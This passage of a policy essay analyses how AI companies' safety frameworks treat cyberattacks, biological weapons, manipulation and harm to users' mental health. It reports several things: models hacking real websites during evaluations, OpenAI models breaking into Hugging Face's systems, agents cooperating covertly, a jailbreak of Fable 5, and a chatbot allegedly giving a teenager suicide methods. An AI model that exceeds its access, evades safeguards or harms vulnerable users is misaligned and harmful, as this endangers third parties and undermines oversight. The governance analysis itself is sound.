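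This may be because some owners can use an advance warning better than others. A CISO can act on advance notice of a dangerous model. An employment regulator has less use for notice because it usually acts on complaints from people who have already lost a job or an opportunity. If so, an owner's ability to act on a warning matters more than its legal duty, but two harms are too few to establish that.

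The sexual exploitation of children complicates the comparison, because a framework could omit this harm when the company treats it more strictly than the harms the framework includes. A capability threshold suits an ability that is harmless at a low level and dangerous at a high one, such as knowledge of biology. No level of ability to produce sexual images of real children is acceptable, so a company may ban the use from the start instead of waiting for a threshold.

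Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gives some support to this reading. It lists child safety first among the harms that the company's safeguards research addresses, but doesn't make it a priority for the Risk Reports. However, the same passage also mentions suicide, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions, which have no comparable body of criminal law. A harm's absence from the thresholds therefore isn't enough to show whether it is banned outright or only being monitored.

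### Anthropic and cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have the most clearly defined owners of any harm on the list, and companies have set thresholds for them more often than for anything except biological and chemical weapons. Yet Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has no threshold for them. It was still in force later that year when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

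The February Risk Report explains how Anthropic chooses its priorities. The company prefers to study a few threats closely because it thinks this will produce better safeguards, many of which may also work against other threats. It looks first for threats that are both likely and very damaging. It sometimes combines the two by estimating expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms. For example, a 1% chance of ten million deaths has the same expected damage as 100,000 certain deaths. AI must also clearly add to the danger from other technologies.

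Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or caused less damage in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Finally, the harder a threat is to detect early and respond to, the more Anthropic favours prevention.

The report doesn't apply these criteria one by one to cyberattacks. It lists cyberattacks with child safety, delusions and job losses as subjects for research outside the Risk Reports, and says that Anthropic monitors attacks to develop defences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, understood the company's reasoning to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. He found the omission "odd, even now" and thought that in practice the company needed to deal with the threat.

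Under the early-warning criterion, a threat deserves less prevention when others can see it coming and respond. The existence of good outside owners is then a reason not to gate the threat, which is the reverse of the ownership view. Anthropic doesn't say this about cyberattacks, but it follows from the criterion. By the same logic, a chatbot that worsens delusions would deserve more prevention, because outsiders are unlikely to see the pattern early.

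Anthropic guards against cyberattacks more strictly than its policy requires. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. When the company later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in cybersecurity as well as biology, according to that model's documentation (Anthropic, 2026). It restricted the related Mythos 5.1 to users it had vetted.

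Anthropic also studies attacks that have already happened. Its threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The report argues that AI's help across every stage of an attack is a greater danger than its help in developing ways to exploit software flaws alone. If so, testing whether a model can exploit a certain flaw would miss much of the problem. This is one possible argument for watching real attacks closely instead of relying on a threshold.

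If the table recorded what companies do rather than what they have promised, Anthropic's entry for cyberattacks would read "gated", like those of the other five companies. The distinction still matters because outsiders could compare OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra with a rule about critical cyber capabilities that was already in its framework. Anthropic had no such rule when it made its decision about Mythos Preview, and it could decide differently next time without breaking a commitment. Mowshowitz is relaxed about this for now. He expects a leading company to act if a model is obviously dangerous, even when it has crossed no threshold, and to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model has crossed. But he argues that such flexibility defeats the purpose of agreeing on rules in advance.

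Cyberattacks have also returned to Anthropic's policy as part of the risk from misaligned models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the open internet during an evaluation, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found these cases only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. It then raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A website's owner has the same problem whether a criminal or a misaligned model hacked the site, but Anthropic's policy has a threshold only for hacking by a misaligned model.

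### Lists written for governments

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the documents it writes for governments cover them. To comply with California's SB 53, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. The company evaluates models' abilities in tiers for each category. Its June 2026 proposal to governments recommends that the law require developers to address offensive cyber operations, which it treats as a priority alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

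Part of the reason is that SB 53 covers some cyberattacks, as a California Assembly analysis shows. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. That gives developers a reason to put what the law requires in their frameworks and their other promises in a document where a breach would cost less. This is roughly what the theory of risk colonization would predict.

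It also looks like accountability in Bovens's sense, but here the pressure comes from a legislature that wrote a list of harms. There is no sign that hospitals or power companies asked Anthropic to add cyberattacks. Companies have also influenced one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, reports an emerging consensus among its members on core thresholds for cyber risk.

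The European Union's list is slightly longer. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. Manipulation could therefore have a gate in Europe, although of the six companies, only Google DeepMind had set a threshold for it by December 2025.

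Discrimination isn't one of the code's four specified risks, although EU law has required member states to have bodies that promote equal treatment since the early 2000s. Loss of control, which had no such body, is one of the four. If existing owners inside government had decided which harms to list, discrimination would have been a strong candidate. The EU deals with discrimination mainly through other parts of the AI Act, such as its rules for systems that employers use to choose staff. Developers describe a similar division of labour in their own policies.

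The California law and the European code have also changed which harms have owners. The EU's AI Office now receives companies' frameworks, including their plans for loss of control, a harm that no public body was responsible for in September 2023. Counting today's offices would therefore give loss of control an owner and make the ownership view look stronger, even though the companies set their thresholds first.

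## Whether owners came first for cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks had owners 28 years before an AI company set a threshold for them. The ownership view requires that order, but the order proves little by itself, because officials were enforcing the law against discrimination at work even earlier, and no major developer has a threshold for that harm. It is more useful to ask what the owners did, both before companies wrote their frameworks and in 2026, when AI models began to find serious software flaws faster than people could fix them.

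### How cybersecurity acquired its owners

In 1994 a group working from Russia broke into Citibank's payment system and moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. The next year its parent company, Citicorp, hired Steve Katz to run computer security, and people in the field usually call him the first chief information security officer (CISO). Katz later recalled that the bank sent him to reassure its largest corporate customers, so the job involved what Power calls secondary risk from the start.

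The US government then divided responsibility for whole industries among federal agencies. A directive that President Clinton signed in 1998 gave sectors such as banking, electricity and water a lead agency each, and encouraged companies to set up information-sharing centres. Banks opened theirs in 1999. A member reports an attack to the centre, which can warn the other members without naming the victim. In 2013 President Obama set the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16.

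Legal duties came later. New York's 2017 rule requiring banks and insurers to appoint a CISO also gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state's financial regulator. In 2022 Congress told the national cybersecurity agency to write a similar rule for critical infrastructure, with 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule giving public companies four business days to disclose an incident after judging it material.

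The European Union's NIS2 directive, also from 2022, covers medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. These organizations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve their organization's security measures and can be liable for failures.

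All these duties bind the organizations that attackers target, but give them no say over AI models.

### When cyberattacks entered the frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House to test their models for dangers in areas including biology and cybersecurity, and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic published its framework, which METR identifies as the first, in September. The table lists the dangers in each company's first framework, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons counted as one category.

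| Company | First framework | With an outside owner | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN weapons | Model autonomy |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons | Persuasion, model autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Model autonomy, automated AI research |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | None |
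| Microsoft | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons | Advanced autonomy |
| xAI | August 2025, after a February draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons | Loss of control |

The ownership view predicts that owned harms will outnumber unowned ones in the first versions of the frameworks. They do at Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but the numbers are equal at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three are the better test, because the later companies could copy them. Counting nuclear weapons separately would give Anthropic and OpenAI more owned harms than unowned ones, so the result depends partly on how one groups the harms. The omission of discrimination is harder to explain away, because the White House had asked the same companies about it in the same document and none of them included it.

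Anthropic's first policy mentioned cyberattacks only in its early thoughts about a more dangerous level of model. The October 2024 version contained a threshold for CBRN weapons, but Anthropic thought "cyber operations" still required "significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member of the forum had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

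The owners' influence is clearest in the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the cyber threat as sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, a category that governments had spent two decades defining. This is good evidence that an owner supplied the terms for the harm, which is the first step of the ownership mechanism, but not that any operator of critical infrastructure asked for a threshold.

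### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it would give Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, to selected defenders but not to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

The purpose was to give defenders a head start. A model that can find software flaws helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

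Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

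The partners used the model mainly to search their own code for flaws. Many also used it to write fixes and to check new software before releasing it. Other defensive uses include simulating attacks on one's own systems, detecting intrusions and rewriting old programs in safer languages.

Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That averages about 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners, or 25 per partner each week. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix and get customers to install it. Anthropic now considers this work, rather than the search for flaws, the bottleneck.

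In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Most of the new members provide critical infrastructure in industries such as power, water and healthcare, which Anthropic said were not well represented in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

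A single hospital would struggle to qualify on that scale. The CISO with the flawed pharmacy software would benefit if its maker were a partner, because the maker could fix flaws before criminals found them. But she might also receive several urgent notices in a week instead of one, each with a seven-day deadline.

Glasswing supports the idea that a developer puts more effort into a warning when somebody can act on it. But legal duty doesn't seem to have determined who was warned first. Anthropic started mostly with companies that write or protect widely used software, and reached the power and water companies later. The Linux Foundation supports programmers who maintain code that much of the world depends on. Many are volunteers with no legal duty to the people who run that code, but they were useful partners because they could change it.

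### OpenAI's wider circle of defenders

OpenAI preferred to admit more defenders and vary how much each could do. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after the Glasswing announcement, describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users more powerful abilities as they pass stricter checks. The first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large companies.

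OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from later that month, set out how the programme would grow. According to TechInformed's summary, OpenAI argued against reserving advanced models for a small group of approved organizations. It would admit federal, state and local governments, companies that protect large numbers of other users, and smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

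In August OpenAI began to offer its strongest cyber models to security firms for use in their own products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A hospital with no AI specialists could then benefit through a security service it already buys. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to *Daybreak*, the page for its defence products.

Wider access reaches more of the people who are held responsible for a break-in, but it also creates more accounts that a criminal could steal or misuse. Neither company has shown which arrangement prevents more harm.

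OpenAI's framework also had a rule about such models. It rates a model's cyber capability "High" if the model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. At the "Critical" level, a model can do such things against many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". The rating depends on what the model can do, not on how many CISOs are ready to respond.

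Early access also has a limit, because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the company received a government order under export control law.

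The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

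The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported one that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including a competitor's, could identify the same flaws.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

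Unlike a CISO, the government had the authority to stop a commercial model within hours. It acted as a risk owner would, but without a published standard. Anthropic therefore could not have known which safeguard failure would take its product off the market, whereas a hospital's CISO knows before a flaw appears how many days she has to fix it. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners, who were risk owners themselves and were using Mythos 5 for defence.

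Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also complained that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. That complaint is easier to accept because Anthropic conceded that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

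*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models that summer but decided not to publish it. The framework may make the government's decisions more consistent, but outsiders can't check whether the government has followed it. In Bovens's terms, the company must answer to the government, while it is hard for anyone to hold the government to account for the order.

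### A severity scale borrowed from software

Lacking a standard, Anthropic adapted one from computer security. Since 2005, security teams have graded software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Rules such as the hospital's seven-day deadline for severe flaws depend on such grades.

In version 3.1 of CVSS, the basic score has two parts. One measures the damage, through the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). The other measures how easy the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker must get (*V*), how complex the attack is (*X*), what access the attacker needs beforehand (*P*), and whether a user has to do something (*U*). For a flaw that affects only the vulnerable system itself, the formulas are:

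Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Suppose the flaw in the hospital's pharmacy software gives outsiders complete control. *C*, *I* and *A* are 0.56 each, so the impact is 5.87. An attacker can reach the software over the internet (0.85), with a simple attack (0.77), no existing account (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89. The total rounds up to 9.8, which is "Critical". If the attacker had to touch the machine, *V* would fall to 0.2 and the score to 6.8, which is "Medium".

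Anthropic drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it. The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

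The scale therefore differs from the basic CVSS score, which describes the flaw itself and doesn't change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate 0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

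That is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means a rating can fall because competitors have released stronger models, even though nobody has repaired the safeguard. If every developer measures its failures against what others already offer, each stronger model makes the next failure look less serious.

Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The proposed system grades a jailbreak by the gain in capability, its scope and how easily an attacker can use it.

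Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, draws lessons from two decades of experience with CVSS and its successors. The successors were developed because severity scores proved a poor guide to which flaw a team should fix first. One successor, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Another, SSVC, uses a series of questions to help a team decide, for example, whether to act at once or wait for the next routine update. An AI developer with hundreds of reported jailbreaks may need similar tools.

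Other practices also came from computer security. Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks, much as software companies invite reports of flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025, according to its *Publications* page. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the resulting arrangement was the first of its kind for AI. Banks had created a similar arrangement in 1999.

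Cybersecurity therefore gave AI companies a vocabulary, reporting channels and a method of grading, which help explain why the industry could respond to the June order with a draft standard in less than three weeks. Most of the companies had set their cyber thresholds before they had these tools, so the tools can't explain why the thresholds exist.

### Who answers for a biological weapon

Biology has had responsible officials for even longer. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Institutions that receive NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee reviews each project's risks and the laboratory's planned precautions. An institution that ignores the guidelines can lose its funding.

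The rules on dangerous pathogens became much stricter after someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. The next year Congress passed a law that requires laboratories to register if they hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, called "select agents". Each laboratory names a Responsible Official, who must pass an FBI security check and have the authority to make the laboratory comply. The official arranges annual inspections and must report a theft, loss or release immediately.

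The Responsible Official closely fits the definition of a risk owner. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters, and such an official can reduce the danger from a laboratory's own staff.

The AI frameworks address a different danger. To judge whether a model had reached Anthropic's 2024 threshold, the company compared what people with only basic technical training could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year. Someone like that, working at home, doesn't register a laboratory or submit a project to a committee. A Responsible Official nearby has no duty to look for him and would probably never hear of him.

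Companies that make DNA to order are better placed to notice. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009.

US rules have mostly worked through research funding. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Even fully in force, the framework would not have stopped someone using their own money from buying DNA from a supplier that didn't screen.

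Several public bodies are responsible for other parts of the threat. The FBI investigates people who try to make biological weapons, which has been a federal crime since 1989. Public health agencies manage the outbreak if prevention fails. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop such weapons, though it has no inspectors. But only the developer can intervene at the moment a model gives advice.

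The case for calling biological weapons an owned harm therefore depends more on the FBI than on laboratory officials. If they were counted as unowned, the earlier list of eleven would have four owned harms, two of them with gates, and seven unowned harms, three of them with gates. The small difference in favour of the ownership view would then almost disappear.

The owners in biology can also do less with a warning. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the repair to every customer. A health agency that learns of a new AI capability can improve surveillance and stockpile medicines, but it can't quickly make people immune to a new disease. Even in the emergency of 2020, the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and authorise. If companies set thresholds because owners could act on their warnings, they should treat cyberattacks more strictly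 than biological weapons. But all six companies gate biological weapons, and only five gate cyberattacks.

### The neglected response

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster and neglect the institutions that would have to respond to one. The frameworks contain little about how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if a dangerous model got out despite the safeguards.

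His explanation is economic. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on an emergency team that would save 50 organizations, including the developer, $2 million each. The total benefit is $100 million, but the developer's share is only $2 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for the team. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a public promise limits what they can do later and gives competitors and regulators something to use against them.

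Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are intolerable and can't see how others would respond.

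Older fields have ways to coordinate. Each critical infrastructure sector in the United States has a lead agency that brings operators together before an emergency. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard way to classify nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident.

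Mengesha proposes a public registry to do some of this for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organization would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. For example, a power company might promise to disconnect certain control systems within an hour of a warning from an AI developer, and the registry might show that the developer had no procedure for sending one. Organizations with good plans could receive benefits such as access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

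Nobody has tested the registry, and detailed plans could help an attacker, although Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to them. His diagnosis matters more for the ownership view. If companies had written their frameworks in response to outside owners, we would expect the frameworks to explain how those owners would receive a warning and what they would do next. He finds that they don't. Glasswing later supplied some of what was missing for cyberattacks, but as a separate programme that Anthropic ran on its own terms.

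### What the dates can establish

The offices responsible for cyberattacks and laboratory pathogens existed before the AI frameworks, so the frameworks cannot have created them. The order of events is much weaker evidence that the offices led developers to set the thresholds. Both harms are extremely severe, and developers can test for both before a release, so by the developers' account the frameworks would have included them anyway.

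Governments tend to appoint officials for the gravest dangers, so severity could explain both why these risks have owners and why AI safety frameworks set thresholds for them. The owners would then have come first only because governments started worrying about these dangers before AI companies existed.

The risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons may be testable partly because of their owners' work. Security teams have kept a public catalogue of software flaws since 1999, and health officials maintain the list of select agents. An analysis that attributes the frameworks' thresholds to testability could therefore understate the owners' influence.

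The events of 2026 are more informative because the owner acted and the company responded within weeks. After the June order, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It also drafted its severity scale. The order was the most forceful intervention by an outside owner so far, and it changed how the company handled cyberattacks. But Anthropic still did not add a threshold for them when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in July, so the order did not change which harms the framework gates.

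## What happened to manipulation and harm to users' mental health

Manipulation and harm to users' mental health are better cases than cyberattacks and biological weapons for studying what happens when a harm acquires an owner, because the latter two had owners before AI companies wrote their frameworks. In 2023 neither manipulation nor harm to users' mental health had a clear outside owner. Since then, lawmakers, courts and bereaved parents have all put pressure on the companies.

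### Persuasion as a tracked category

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set thresholds for persuasion alongside those for cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It compared models with human persuaders. A model rated "medium" if it could argue as well as a typical newspaper opinion piece, "high" if it matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, and "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI was worried because strong persuasion normally takes people a great deal of effort, but a model could produce it at almost no cost.

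The company could release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and it had to stop developing any model still rated "critical".

OpenAI based one of its tests on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Models wrote replies to the posts, and human raters compared these with members' replies. By early 2025, raters found a reply from OpenAI's best models more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply 80 to 90% of the time, a result the company still rated "medium".

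In February 2025, OpenAI kept other companies from building on the model behind its deep research tool because it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Two months later, it removed persuasion from the framework.

### OpenAI's reasons for removing it

OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where an image or video came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject. It also promised to keep studying AI persuasion and people's relationships with models, including the effects on emotional well-being.

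Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that persuasion had not even become a research category, the status OpenAI gave to nuclear weapons. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the framework's first version.

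OpenAI's appeal to society is a version of the division-of-labour argument, but the company named no institution that would be responsible for the harm. Labels on images can help a voter recognise a fake video, but they don't help someone a chatbot is persuading in a private conversation.

One of the policies that took over the subject is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its goals include protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", which Power calls secondary risk. OpenAI therefore openly weighs harm to itself alongside harm to users in this policy, though this doesn't prove that it moved persuasion there to protect itself.

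The history gives the ownership view mixed support. OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion when no outside office was responsible for that risk, which the view does not predict. OpenAI's later removal of the threshold fits the view better, because nobody could make OpenAI keep it. But on the same day OpenAI also removed nuclear weapons from its framework, even though powerful outside offices were responsible for that risk.

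### Google's threshold and the European code

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google can then release the model to the public only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable.

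The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI uses similar reasoning about speed to decide whether a harm should have a threshold at all.

A Google representative told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company was addressing the danger by tracking models' ability to manipulate people and developing new tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the first results that November. The model manipulated people more effectively than material produced without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models, and it stayed below the level that would trigger a closer assessment.

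European law probably helped to keep attention on manipulation. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm. The EU's Code of Practice, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code companies should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A company could use that clause to assess harm to mental health, but the code doesn't name that harm.

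Google added its threshold two months after the code appeared, which is consistent with legal pressure. But its researchers had published work on manipulative AI in 2024 and used it to decide which harms to test for, so the law may have affected when Google added the threshold more than the idea behind it.

The code's influence on OpenAI is easier to see. OpenAI brought manipulation back in the governance framework it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. That framework gives three tiers of capability for each of the other main risks but none for manipulation, although the code calls for measurable tiers. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework, which no longer covers persuasion, is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

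The subject has also spread to another company: xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests for manipulation alongside tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

Having a threshold for manipulation doesn't guarantee that a company's models will behave better. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models were willing to argue for harmful positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become less willing, while Google's had become more willing, even though Google was the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. The comparison is imperfect because the study measured models' willingness, whereas Google's threshold concerns how much they could achieve.

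Google's threshold would not cover the man whose chatbot confirms his delusion either, because it concerns people who deliberately misuse a model, and nobody is trying to manipulate him.

### How many users are in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, in the post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column shows the post's percentages applied to the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month.

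| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of each problem, then estimated how often matching conversations occurred. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the results substantially.

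A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction *p* of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector correctly flags a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. The share of users it flags is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If the detector flags 0.07% of users, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one user in 10,000, the true figure is about 600,000 people. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000, the true figure is about 200,000. Both detectors would look extremely accurate by most standards. OpenAI did not publish the error rates outsiders would need to make this correction.

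The figures also don't show what caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product with 800 million users will have many at-risk users. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow users over time. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose a system in which clinicians report suspected cases and patients can donate their conversations for researchers to link to health records. This would provide "denominators and effect sizes" in place of anecdotes.

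Even so, the estimates were an advance, because outsiders had no other way to learn how common these conversations were. They came two months after a lawsuit over a teenager's death, which fits the claim in *The Other Half of AI Safety* that labs measure what others press them to measure.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family, given him information about methods and offered to help write a note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

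OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

The Raines relied on product liability law, which holds companies liable for defective designs and for failing to warn of dangers. Besides damages, they asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and regular audits by an independent monitor. If the court granted the last request, it would create something close to a risk owner, though only for one company.

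Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and the other three came from people who said that ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. Those three are the most relevant to the man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, because the injuries they allege are like his. The California courts have since consolidated cases against OpenAI so that one judge can handle their common questions.

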